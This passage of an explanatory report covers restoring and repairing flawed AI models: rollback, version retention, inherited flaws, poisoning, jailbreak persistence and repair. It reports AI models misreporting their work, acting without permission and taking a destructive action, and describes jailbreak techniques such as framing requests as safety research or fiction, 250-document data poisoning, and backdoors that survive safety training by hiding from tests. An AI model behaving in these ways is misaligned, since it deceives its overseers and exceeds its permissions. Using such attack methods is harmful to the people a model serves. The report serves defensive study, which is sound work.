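| Retrieval index and documents | They determine what the model reads before it answers. The index must also match the embedding model that searches it. |
| Agent memory | A faulty version may have saved notes that mislead the restored one. |
| Training data and code | They let the developer train a new version if no stored one is good. |

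Some of these parts depend closely on the weights. For example, the probes in Anthropic's newer monitors read the main model's activations. A probe trained on one version's activations may give meaningless scores on another's, so an operator who restores an old model but keeps the new probe could have a monitor that no longer works and not notice.

The retrieval index needs its own check. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), of the consultancy Thoughtworks, point out in *AI Assurance* that retrieval and generation fail separately. If the index is corrupted, a perfectly restored model will write fluent answers based on the wrong documents. Badagi and colleagues also want teams to retest their prompts whenever the model changes.

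In a non-binding guide to the EU AI Act, Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), recommends that providers of high-risk systems automatically back up their models, algorithms, logs and data, and have tools ready to restore them. It also recommends keeping records of where training data came from and how it has changed, known as data lineage. Without these records, a developer who knows that some of the data is poisoned may be unable to tell which versions of the model were trained on it.

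A developer who loses a model's weights can use the same data and code to train a similar model, but probably not an identical one, because a new training run usually produces slightly different weights.

### Corrupted files

Corruption is the easiest fault to fix from a backup, provided the backup isn't corrupted too. AESIA gives the example of a system that helps police detect false crime reports and runs in several data centres, so that losing one doesn't stop the service. Those live copies can't replace a backup, because if the sites synchronise their files, they may also copy a corrupted one. In AESIA's example, a deployment tool also distributes each new version across the whole infrastructure.

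*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in the US and four other countries, recommends backup storage that nobody can alter, especially for logs. TechInformed reports that separate guidance on AI supply chains from the NSA and its allies recommends a registry of verified model versions, with digital fingerprints and signatures. The fingerprints and signatures can show that a file has been altered, but not that the model learned a flaw during training.

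### The GPT-4o rollback

A bad update is also easy to reverse if the operator notices it quickly, because the previous version was in use only days before. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

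The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

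In OpenAI's tests before release, the new version generally did well on standard sets of questions. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to launch. The A/B test was poorly suited to finding sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to cause it.

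OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users soon reported that ChatGPT was excessively flattering and even supported delusions and destructive ideas (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

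Conditions for recovery were about as favourable as they could be. The fault showed up in ordinary conversations, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users who could notice it, and OpenAI still had the previous version and controlled the service. Even so, some users had the faulty model for four or five days.

The rollback may not have removed the sycophancy entirely. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. The company called the restored version "more balanced" and kept working on further fixes.

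### A test of rollback in a simulated robot

Rollback can fail even when the previous version is sound. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested rollback on a simulated robot arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects, with a separate software module for each skill. They activated an upgraded module, then disturbed the simulation with sensor noise, slower motor responses, a different distribution of objects, or all three at once. A monitor could trigger a rollback to the previous version in response.

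Rollback succeeded in 191 of 240 attempts (79.6%). Qin and colleagues counted a success when a rollback triggered by the monitor restored a safe, working state, so the figure leaves out any problems the monitor missed. The success rate barely changed with the kind of disturbance, and the best and worst results differed by only two successes in 60 attempts. Task performance recovered only partly after a rollback, which is unsurprising if the older module had to work with the same noisy sensors and slow motors.

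An upgrade can also break the procedure for rolling it back. Qin and colleagues describe a new grasping module that grips 40% harder and skips an alignment check. Each grasp stays within the safety limits, but the rollback procedure relied on that check. Their full system tests for such problems before it activates a module. They estimate from that system's logs, not from new runs, that the success rate would fall to 58.3% without the test. A language-model agent could have a similar problem if its new version saved memories in a format the old one couldn't read.

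The 80% figure is weak evidence of how often rollback would work for a chatbot, and it may be too high even for a real robot. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator restores an earlier state instantly, whereas a real arm may have to move to a safe position while touching something.

### When every stored version has the flaw

Suppose a company releases a new version of its fraud-detection model every two months. It makes each version by training the previous one further on recent payments, and it keeps only the three latest versions. Thieves get mislabelled payments into the training data for version 2, which teaches the model to approve any payment with a certain phrase in its reference line. The company discovers this in month 9, when it is using version 5.

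| Version | Released | Has the flaw? | Still stored in month 9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 0 | No | No, deleted in month 6 |
| 2 | Month 2 | Yes | No, deleted in month 8 |
| 3 | Month 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Month 6 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Month 8 | Yes | Yes, in use |

Versions 3 to 5 have the flaw because each started from the weights of the one before. All three files are intact, but restoring any of them would leave the thieves' method working. The company deleted the only clean version three months before it found the flaw.

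To avoid this, an operator has to keep each version, after replacing it, for longer than a flaw can go undiscovered. Version 2 replaced version 1 in month 2, and the discovery came seven months later, so the company should have kept version 1 for more than seven months after replacing it. If D is the delay before discovery and T is the time between releases, the number of versions to keep, including the one in use, is

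⌊D / T⌋ + 2,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Here, D / T is 3.5, so the company needed to keep five versions.

Keeping a fixed number of versions gives less protection when releases become more frequent. Three versions are enough for flaws discovered in less than four months if releases are two months apart, but only for flaws discovered in less than two weeks if releases are weekly. With weekly releases, the company would need to keep 32 versions to recover from a flaw discovered after seven months.

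Storing that many sets of weights is affordable. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so 32 versions need about 4.5 terabytes. The training data may take much more space, and the company may have to delete personal information in it. Each extra copy also gives thieves another target. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* advises organisations to plan how to delete components such as training and validation models irretrievably. One compromise is to keep every recent version and only some older ones, such as one per quarter. The company might then have to go back further than necessary, but it would be more likely to have a clean version than if it kept only recent ones.

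### How long a flaw can stay hidden

An operator can't know the detection delay, D, in advance, and figures on typical delays are hard to find. Badagi and colleagues mention teams discovering changes in model behaviour weeks after the changes began, but give no data.

Learned flaws can take much longer to discover than the GPT-4o fault did. A model with a backdoor can pass every test that doesn't include the trigger. Many other flaws produce answers that look plausible and cause no error message. A flaw that affects one conversation in a million will appear only about once every 100 days at a company that handles 10,000 conversations a day, and someone still has to recognise it.

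### Finding the last clean version

Once the company has found a flaw, it can check which of its stored versions have it. If the flaw persists in every version after it first appears, the company can test the middle version first and halve the remaining range after each result. If the latest of 32 versions is known to be flawed, five tests are enough to find the last clean one.

This works only if the test is reliable. An attack designed for version 5 may fail on version 2 even though version 2 has the same weakness. In Google's tests of Gemini, old attacks mostly failed on a newer model that was still vulnerable to new ones. The flaw may also appear only occasionally. If it appears in 2% of attempts, a test of 100 attempts has about a 13% chance of missing it.

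The company can also use data lineage to find the boundary. If it can identify the mislabelled payments, it can look up which version first used them. When the records and the tests point to different versions, the older of the two is the safer choice.

The company can then restore version 1 and train it on the later data without the mislabelled payments, if it has kept that data. If the flaw was already in a pre-trained model that the company bought, version 1 has it too, and keeping more of its own versions wouldn't have helped.

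### The drawbacks of older versions

Going back to an old version also brings back weaknesses that later versions fixed. For example, an operator who rolled back from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 because of an unrelated fault would get a model that malicious web pages can hijack much more easily.

An older model may also fit current conditions less well. AESIA distinguishes changes in a model's inputs from changes in the correct response to the same input. A fraud model can face the first when customers start using a new payment app, and the second when a kind of payment that used to be harmless becomes a sign of fraud. Rolling back may make either problem worse, because the old model learned from even older data. Version 1 in the example might still be useful for a few days while the company trains a replacement, perhaps with staff checking large payments.

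### Retired and released versions

Many companies don't hold the weights of the models they use. They send requests to a provider's service, so they can back up their own prompts, settings and documents but not the model. Badagi and colleagues warn that providers retire and update models on schedules their customers don't control. The model a saved prompt was written for may no longer be available, or an unannounced update may mean the prompt runs on different weights. Customers can also lose access for other reasons, as when a government order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

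Customers may not know that a model has changed. OpenAI didn't proactively announce the April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. Badagi and colleagues recommend that customers test their prompts continuously, rather than only when they release something new.

A company that downloads openly released weights can keep an old version for as long as it likes, but the developer can't withdraw a faulty one. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said that an open model couldn't have been rolled back the way GPT-4o was. The developer can publish a corrected version, but some users will never install it, and others may deliberately keep the faulty one.

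### Actions that can't be undone

Lonkar notes that rollback restores an agent's configuration, but that some actions the agent has already taken outside it can't be undone. For example, an email stays sent, and a payment may be impossible to recover.

Some of the damage can be repaired from other records, but this can be slow. GitProtect's *Why backup and recovery must be part of your AI agent security* describes an incident at PocketOS, whose software helps rental businesses manage bookings. After an AI agent took a destructive action, these businesses had no records of recent reservations and new sign-ups when people arrived to collect their vehicles. Staff had to reconstruct what they could from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. Restoring an earlier version of the agent would not have recovered the bookings. GitProtect concludes that PocketOS relied too heavily on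 its provider's own backups, but GitProtect sells backup services and so has an interest in that conclusion.

Operators need separate backups of any data an agent can change and a log of its actions so that they know what to repair. They can also make some actions reversible, for example by holding emails for a few minutes before sending them or moving deleted files to a recycle bin. Where that is impossible, a person can approve the action first.

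Lonkar also recommends trying a new version on limited traffic before adopting it fully. Suppose full traffic is 10,000 tasks a day, and a faulty agent takes a harmful, irreversible action in 1% of its tasks. Over three days, it would take 300 such actions with full traffic but 15 with 5% of the traffic. However, a fault that affects fewer people may take longer to notice.

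## Why is a newly found vulnerability often present in other versions of a model?

A newly found vulnerability is often present in other versions of a model because developers rarely build a version from scratch. A new version may start from the same pre-trained weights as the last one, use the same training data or objectives, or be trained to imitate the last version's answers. Each of these can pass on a flaw along with the abilities the developer wanted to keep. As a result, even a company that has backed up every version may not have one without the flaw.

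### Old flaws, surviving flaws and new flaws

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak in version 5 of a chatbot. If versions 3 and 4 already had the same weakness, rolling back to them won't help, and neither will upgrading to version 6 if it still has the weakness. But if version 5 introduced the weakness, the operator can go back to version 4 and lose only what version 5 improved.

Whether a flaw existed in earlier versions of a model and whether it persists in later ones are separate questions that need separate evidence. To show that a flaw is old, someone has to run the attack on earlier versions, as Anthropic did when it found that older Claude models could reproduce the Fable 5 result. To show that a flaw survives, someone has to attack the later versions, preferably with attacks adapted to them. Showing that a flaw is new is hardest, because a failed attack on an earlier version doesn't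 prove that the version lacks the flaw.

### A shared base model

Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour mainly where the model makes errors on the new examples. In the 100-input model used earlier to explain adversarial training, the program adjusts each weight in proportion to the error times the value of that weight's input. If input 37 is zero in every fine-tuning example, weight 37 never changes, however long the training runs. A backdoor triggered by a large value of input 37 then passes into the new version intact.

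In a real network, each weight affects the response to many inputs, so fine-tuning on unrelated examples may weaken or distort the flaw. But the developer can't count on this if none of the examples expose the flaw. In some tests, researchers have failed to remove planted backdoors even by training the model to behave safely.

Several releases can share one base model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra but plans to keep using its base model for later GPT-6 models. The company intends to look for the root cause of Astra's faults and to reward the correct behaviour in reinforcement learning. This plan is reasonable if the faults arose in fine-tuning, but if they arose in pre-training, every model built on that base starts with them.

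### Reused training data

A developer who trains a new base model from scratch can still reproduce an old flaw if the training data contains the same poison. Collections of web text tend to grow, so the pages that poisoned version 1 may still be in the data for version 2, along with a great deal of newer text.

Diluting poisoned documents with more clean data seems to offer little protection against planted backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish, so that a model would learn to write gibberish after that phrase. The backdoor didn't form reliably with 100 such documents, but it formed at every model size with 250.

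The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up a much smaller share of its data, about 0.00016%, yet they worked about equally well on both models. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their proportion.

An attacker could easily publish 250 web pages. If the result holds for larger models, doubling the training data for the next version gives no extra protection against malicious pages already in the data. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and it isn't clear that 250 documents would be enough to plant a subtler one, such as writing insecure code, or to affect a model many times larger. The study is also weak evidence about accidental flaws, because a mild bias in ordinary text has no consistent trigger, so its effect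 may well depend on how common it is.

### Training on a predecessor's outputs

Developers often train one model, called the student, on text written by another, called the teacher. This method is known as distillation. The student will probably copy any visible mistakes in the teacher's answers, but the developer can at least search for these mistakes and remove them.

A model can pick up some traits from another model's output even when the text shows no sign of them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training.

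Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. One teacher gave malicious answers after training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output, but a student trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to almost 10% of unrelated questions. Students of normal teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

The trait generally passed from teacher to student only when both came from the same base model. It passed between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which, according to Cloud and colleagues, started from the same initial weights.

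A model with two weights shows why this happens. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. Suppose the teacher and the student both start with both weights at 0, and training the teacher to have some trait changes its weights to 0.4 and 0.3. If the question that reveals the trait has the inputs 1 and 0, the teacher's output is 0.4 and the student's is 0.

The student now learns from an unrelated question with inputs 1 and 2. The teacher's output is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 and the student's is 0, so the error is 1.0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program adds 0.1 × 1.0 × 1 = 0.1 to the student's first weight and 0.1 × 1.0 × 2 = 0.2 to its second. The student's output on the question that reveals the trait is now 0.1, a quarter of the way to the teacher's, although the student was not trained on that question.

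In general, let Δ be the change that the trait made to the teacher's weights, g the gradient of the output for the unrelated question, and η (eta) the learning rate. The student's weights change by

s = η (g · Δ) g, so that s · Δ = η (g · Δ)².

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves towards it. Cloud and colleagues prove a version of this for real networks, but only for one very small training step, with student and teacher starting from identical weights. If their starting weights differ, a given weight may have a different role in each network, so imitating the teacher's numbers may not bring the student closer to the teacher's trait.

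If a developer trains version 6 on filtered answers from version 5, and both versions start from the same base model, version 6 could inherit a flaw that no inspection of the answers would reveal. Using a new base model for version 6 would mostly prevent this, but version 6 could still learn flaws that are visible in the answers.

Outsiders can also copy a model in this way, and the model's developer can't fix those copies. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a model trained on another's outputs can acquire advanced abilities without the original's safeguards. Such a copy might help with a cyberattack that the original would refuse to assist.

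### The same training goals

Models built on different base models can share a weakness because their developers train them towards similar goals. A chatbot is trained both to help its users and to refuse dangerous requests, and an attacker can exploit the conflict between these goals by making a dangerous request look like one the chatbot should help with.

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) suggests how widespread the resulting weaknesses are. In December 2025, Young tested ten models from eight developers with an attack method published eight months earlier, using the same 100 harmful requests for each model. In this method, an attacking model starts several conversations with the target at once, drops the ones that are going badly, and changes its approach when the target refuses. The method's inventors had tested it on three models, where it succeeded 97% to 100% of the time.

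| Model | Weights | Requests that succeeded | Total queries used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 100% | 893 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 100% | 1,392 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 billion | 99% | 2,619 |
| GLM-4.6 | 357 billion | 99% | 7,624 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 97% | 4,170 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 671 billion | 96% | 10,325 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21 billion | 78% | 24,456 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 117 billion | 73% | 24,301 |
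| MiniMax M2 | 230 billion | 55% | 13,063 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 42% | 8,658 |

Nineteen of the 100 requests succeeded against all ten models, and 79 succeeded against at least eight. Model size made no clear difference. The most effective openings presented the request as academic or safety research, which Young interprets as exploiting the models' training to be helpful. This fits the idea that shared goals produce shared weaknesses, although overlap in the training data could also explain it.

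Models built with similar goals can still differ in how well they resist attacks. Kimi K2 Thinking has the same architecture and number of weights as Kimi K2, but it reasons at length before it answers, and less than half as many attacks succeeded against it. Young attributes the difference to the reasoning. Kimi K2 Thinking was also released as a separate model with additional training, which may also have helped.

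The exact rates are uncertain because DeepSeek V3.1 both wrote the attacks and judged whether they worked. On a sample of 500 conversations, a second judge agreed with it 78.8% of the time and was generally less likely to call an answer harmful. The study included no GPT-5, Claude or Gemini model. It shows that an attack method kept working against newer models, which is weaker than showing that one developer's flaw passed from version to version.

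### Fixes that cover only the reported examples

When someone reports a jailbreak, the quickest repair is to train the model, or a filter, on that jailbreak and close variants of it. Suppose a weakness has 1,000 working phrasings and testers report 50 of them. If the fix blocks those 50 and five variants of each, 700 still work, even though a test on the 50 reported phrasings would show an attack success rate of zero.

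Google's tests of Gemini showed the same gap between old and new attacks. Young also found that models that resisted one kind of approach often complied when the attacker presented the same content as fiction.

Developers check that old jailbreaks stay fixed. For example, OpenAI runs regression tests on GPT-6 Astra that retry the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. These tests can catch an old fault that has come back, but they can't show that the developer has fixed the weakness behind it.

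Fixes can also be limited to one subject. Xander Davies's team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of most leading developers. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, he said the team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other kinds of harm. Davies attributes the difference to the companies' work on a small set of dangerous requests. The model is little better defended than before against requests outside that set.

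### Do newer versions resist attacks better?

The most detailed comparison of successive versions, *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), found no consistent improvement. It tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 1 to 3, and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 to 3, including several dated versions of each GPT model and several sizes of Llama and Qwen.

They ran three kinds of test:

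- **Misclassification.** The model performed five simple language tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Liu and colleagues used existing collections of adversarial text, in which small changes to the instructions or the question are meant to cause a wrong answer.
- **Jailbreaks.** Three automated methods, GPTfuzz, PAIR and TAP, rewrote forbidden questions to get past the model's refusals. GPT-4 judged the answers.
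- **Hallucination.** The model had to choose between a correct answer and a plausible false one written by another model. Guessing would be right half the time.

For each test that allowed it, they compared the model's score on ordinary inputs with its score under attack. The relative drop is (ordinary score − score under attack) / ordinary score. The results below are for the three versions of GPT-3.5 on film reviews, with adversarial instructions and no worked examples in the prompt.

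| Version of GPT-3.5 | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 87.4% | 55.6% | 36% |
| November 2023 | 18.9% | 3.8% | 80% |
| January 2024 | 74.2% | 43.0% | 42% |

The November version was the worst of the three on all five tasks, and the January version recovered only part of the loss. In the hallucination test, the November version was also the worst on dialogue and question answering. But it was the best at resisting jailbreaks, and an operator who chose it for that reason would have got a much less reliable classifier.

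An accuracy of 18.9% on a task with two possible answers is far below chance, so the attack can't be the main problem. Liu and colleagues found that the November version often ignored the required answer format, so its low score partly measures how well it follows instructions.

GPT-4 has a similar complication. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, with three worked examples in the prompt, ordinary accuracy fell from 87.1% in the oldest version to 68.5% in the newest. Under attack, the newest version scored 65.2%, only about three percentage points lower. Its users still get worse answers than users of the oldest version, but more because it lost ordinary accuracy than because it became less robust.

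The jailbreak results don't have this problem, and they are mixed. The newest GPT-4o resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessors. Of the four GPT-4 versions, the newest did worst against GPTfuzz, and the oldest did worst against PAIR and TAP. The small instruction-tuned Llama 3 did better than its Llama 2 counterpart against two of the methods and worse against the third. Among the 32-billion-weight Qwen models, the newest refused plain harmful questions most reliably but was worse than earlier versions at resisting the rewritten ones.

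Liu and colleagues suspected that safety work on one problem was causing damage elsewhere, so they fine-tuned a Qwen2 model with 7 billion weights on about 20,000 safety examples. The model then resisted all three jailbreak methods better but did worse on three of the five classification tasks. This shows that the trade-off is real and easy to cause, although a single experiment on a small model can't explain what OpenAI did to GPT-3.5.

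### A change of model during weekly tests

A customer who uses a model's general name can receive a new version without asking for one. Starting in the fourth week of 2024, Liu and colleagues repeated the misclassification tests weekly on the models OpenAI supplied under the general names for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

GPT-4 hardly changed, but GPT-3.5 changed abruptly between 12 and 19 February. This was because OpenAI switched the general model name from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 version on 16 February. When the prompt had no worked examples, accuracy fell on three of the five tasks, with and without attacks, and rose on another. On the fifth, accuracy improved under attack but otherwise stayed about the same. A company that used the model for only one of these tasks might have seen a clear improvement or decline.

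The newest GPT-4o version in the study dates from November 2024, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6. The misclassification tests also used ready-made attacks, which may have missed weaknesses specific to each version. The study is good evidence that an update can make a model less robust, but it can't show how often this happens with current models.

### Where safeguards have improved

Davies gives the clearest evidence of progress. His team jailbroke one model in about ten minutes using an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours to jailbreak a model released six months later. Both were universal jailbreaks, which are harder to find than a prompt that produces one offensive reply.

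The team has still broken every model it has tested. Davies calls the time needed to break a model a rough measure, and it depends on the attackers' skill. His team has been developing better attacks for two years, so the increase in time may understate how much the safeguards improved. But attackers elsewhere can improve too, and he expects their methods to become more complex.

Models' greater ability explains little of their gain in resistance to attack. In a contest that AISI ran with Gray Swan, models that did better on difficult science questions were only slightly harder to attack. Davies attributes most of the progress to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and additional safety training. Resistance also varies widely between developers. His team jailbroke some of the latest models in about 30 minutes, while others took about five hours. He has seen much less progress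 when attackers have the weights, since they can remove the safeguards.

Davies's account is compatible with the results of Liu and colleagues. A new version resists an attack better when its developer has worked on that kind of attack, but it may become more vulnerable to attacks nobody was checking for. If the improvement comes from a classifier, the weakness may still be in the model behind it. But an operator who has to roll back may still be able to run the older model behind the newer classifier.

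OpenAI has also reported large gains on particular tests, including an internal test of attacks that try to extract the private reasoning a model produces before it answers. Adaptive attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Because both the model and the safeguards changed, the comparison doesn't show how much the models themselves improved.

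### GPT-6.1 Astra

Between those two versions, OpenAI built GPT-6.1 Astra, which it planned to release in October. On 28 September 2026, it said it had shelved the model for failing to meet the company's safety and alignment standards (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

The model had become less prone to "laziness", or giving up on a task too easily. But it had become worse in two other ways, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Pearl (2026) in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. It wasn't always truthful with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

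Earlier that month, OpenAI had presented the previous version's handling of authorisation as a strength. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The press reports give no comparable rate for GPT-6.1 Astra, so the size of the regression is unknown.

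Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. Training could get the balance wrong by rewarding a model for finishing tasks despite obstacles. If one of those obstacles is a missing permission, the reward may also strengthen the habit of going ahead without it. OpenAI hadn't identified the actual cause when it shelved the model.

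OpenAI found the regression before release, so customers stayed on GPT-6 Astra. The older version was a suitable replacement because the worst of the problem appeared only in the new version.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6.1 Astra, has a milder version of one of the same faults. OpenAI released it on 17 November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to OpenAI's safety overview, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model is level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. This resembles GPT-6.1 Astra's lack of candour about its actions. The two versions may have inherited the tendency from a common source, or similar training may have produced it twice. The quoted passages don't link the two faults.

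OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra had become less resistant to jailbreaks, so it adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests. A customer who upgrades from GPT-6 Astra gets much stronger protection against the theft of private reasoning, but has reason to check the model's progress reports more carefully.

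## Why is it hard to remove a flaw from a model?

A flaw is hard to remove from a model because the weights that cause it usually also produce behaviour the developer wants to keep. When an operator has no clean version to restore, someone has to change the model or put a filter in front of it. Any such fix can leave part of the flaw in place or damage something that used to work.

### Software bugs and model flaws

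Suppose a booking program rejects 31 August because a programmer assumed every month has 30 days. A colleague can find the faulty line, change it, and rerun the tests. She can also trace which other parts of the program use its result, so she knows what else to check.

A model has no single line of code that can be corrected to remove a flaw. Suppose a small model approves a payment if its total score is above 0.5. The model adds a weight of 0.3 if the payment has a certain phrase in its reference, 0.3 if the recipient is known, and 0.4 if the amount is small. A large fraudulent payment with the phrase and a known recipient scores 0.6, so the model approves it. A small honest payment to a known recipient, without the phrase, scores 0.7 and is also approved.

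The developer now trains the model on the fraudulent payment until that payment's total is 0. Training changes each weight in proportion to its input, so it lowers the first two weights from 0.3 to 0 and leaves the third at 0.4. The model now rejects the fraudulent payment, but the honest payment's total is now only 0.4, so the model rejects that too.

A person could do better by lowering only the first weight, to −0.3, so that the fraud scores 0 and the honest payment still scores 0.7. This is easy with three weights whose meanings are known, but nobody can read the meanings of the billions of weights in a language model. Developers therefore mix ordinary examples into the training, which protects the behaviour those examples cover.

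Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of deliberate tampering. One is malicious code hidden in a model's files, which malware scanners can look for, and the other is a backdoor that the model learned in training. A learned backdoor is less exact than a password check in a program. Microsoft found that incomplete or corrupted versions of a trigger often activated it, and in some models a single token was enough. A repair that blocks only the exact trigger would leave these variants working.

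Developers have four main kinds of repair, listed here from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Repair | What changes | Cost | What it can leave behind | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer filter | A separate classifier or rule | Training a small model | The whole flaw, behind the filter | Harmless requests that resemble attacks |
| Fine-tuning | Many weights, through further training | Minutes on one processor for a small model, much more for a large one | Any behaviour the examples don't bring out | Abilities that share weights with the flaw |
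| Editing or unlearning | Chosen weights, or the influence of chosen data | Meant to be a small fraction of the original training | Traces of the flaw or of poisoned data | Accuracy, sometimes severely |
| Retraining | Every weight | The whole original training | The effects of bad data nobody identified | Individual answers, because the result is a new model |

### Adding or updating a filter

A filter is the quickest repair because the developer doesn't have to touch the model. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a developer who had seen a single successful jailbreak could block others of the same type. They used six published attack strategies, and their best method had four steps:

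1. The developer collects one successful jailbreak for each strategy.
2. A language model writes 1,000 variations per strategy, which keep the style of the jailbreak but ask for different harmful things.
3. The developer trains a safety classifier on these variations and on ordinary requests.
4. The developer sets the classifier's threshold so that it refuses about as many ordinary requests as before.

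Averaged over three language models, this reduced the success rate of new attacks by 99.6% when they used the same strategies, and by 93.6% when they used altered versions, such as a different code to disguise the request. When the classifier trained without the variations, attacks of both types together succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the full set.

The filter refused ordinary requests only slightly more often. Peng and colleagues think this was partly because its training included requests from the same collection they used to test it. They also chose the altered attacks in advance, and acknowledge that attackers who know how the method works may be able to design attacks that get past it.

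The benefit also depends on how soon the developer notices the attack. Suppose a jailbreak produces 100 harmful answers a day, the developer notices it after five days, and the new filter takes another day. By then, the model has given 600 harmful answers. If the filter cuts the rate by a factor of 15, about seven a day still get through, adding up to another 600 in three months. Peng and colleagues consider rapid response more suitable when each failure does little harm, and say it may be inadequate on its own when a single answer could cause a disaster.

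Anthropic applied a similar idea to a deployed system when it repaired Fable 5 by training a new classifier on one reported technique. It announced the fix 18 days after the government's order. Anthropic also said it would start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and that it was creating a team to monitor reports around the clock. It proposed rating jailbreaks by how much ability they give an attacker, how many tasks they work for, how much effort they take to use, and how easily others could find them.

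A filter leaves the flaw in the model's weights, so anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the filter. Filters also do little against faults that don't look suspicious. A classifier may detect a request for a weapon, but it would need the correct drug dose to detect one that is slightly wrong.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can correct the model itself. The developer collects inputs that bring out the flaw, pairs them with good responses, and trains the model on these pairs. This can work well when the developer can produce the failure at will.

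In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied eight backdoors in six models with up to about 8 billion weights. Each backdoor had its own three-word trigger and made the model do something unusual, such as switch to French or write only in capitals. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on web text in which 1% of the samples contained the trigger followed by a normal continuation. Twenty training steps were enough to suppress it, which with their settings is about 84 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with pre-training.

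For comparison, researchers trained backdoored models on the same kind of text without any triggers. The backdoors remained intact because none of the examples exposed them.

Safety training can fail to remove a flaw from a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then applied standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger better, so it appeared safe in tests but kept the backdoor. A plausible explanation is that the training penalised the model for responding to inputs that resembled the trigger, which taught it to respond only to the real one.

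*Sleeper Agents* shows that developers can't rely on ordinary safety training to remove a backdoor, but it doesn't show that removal is impossible. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes two later advances. In controlled tests, simple probes on a model's activations could detect when a planted backdoor was about to act. Given a triggered case and an ordinary one, the probes would score the triggered case higher more than 99% of the time. Targeted latent adversarial training, which attacks the model's activations instead of its text input, also improved removal without requiring developers to know the trigger.

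### Searching for an unknown trigger

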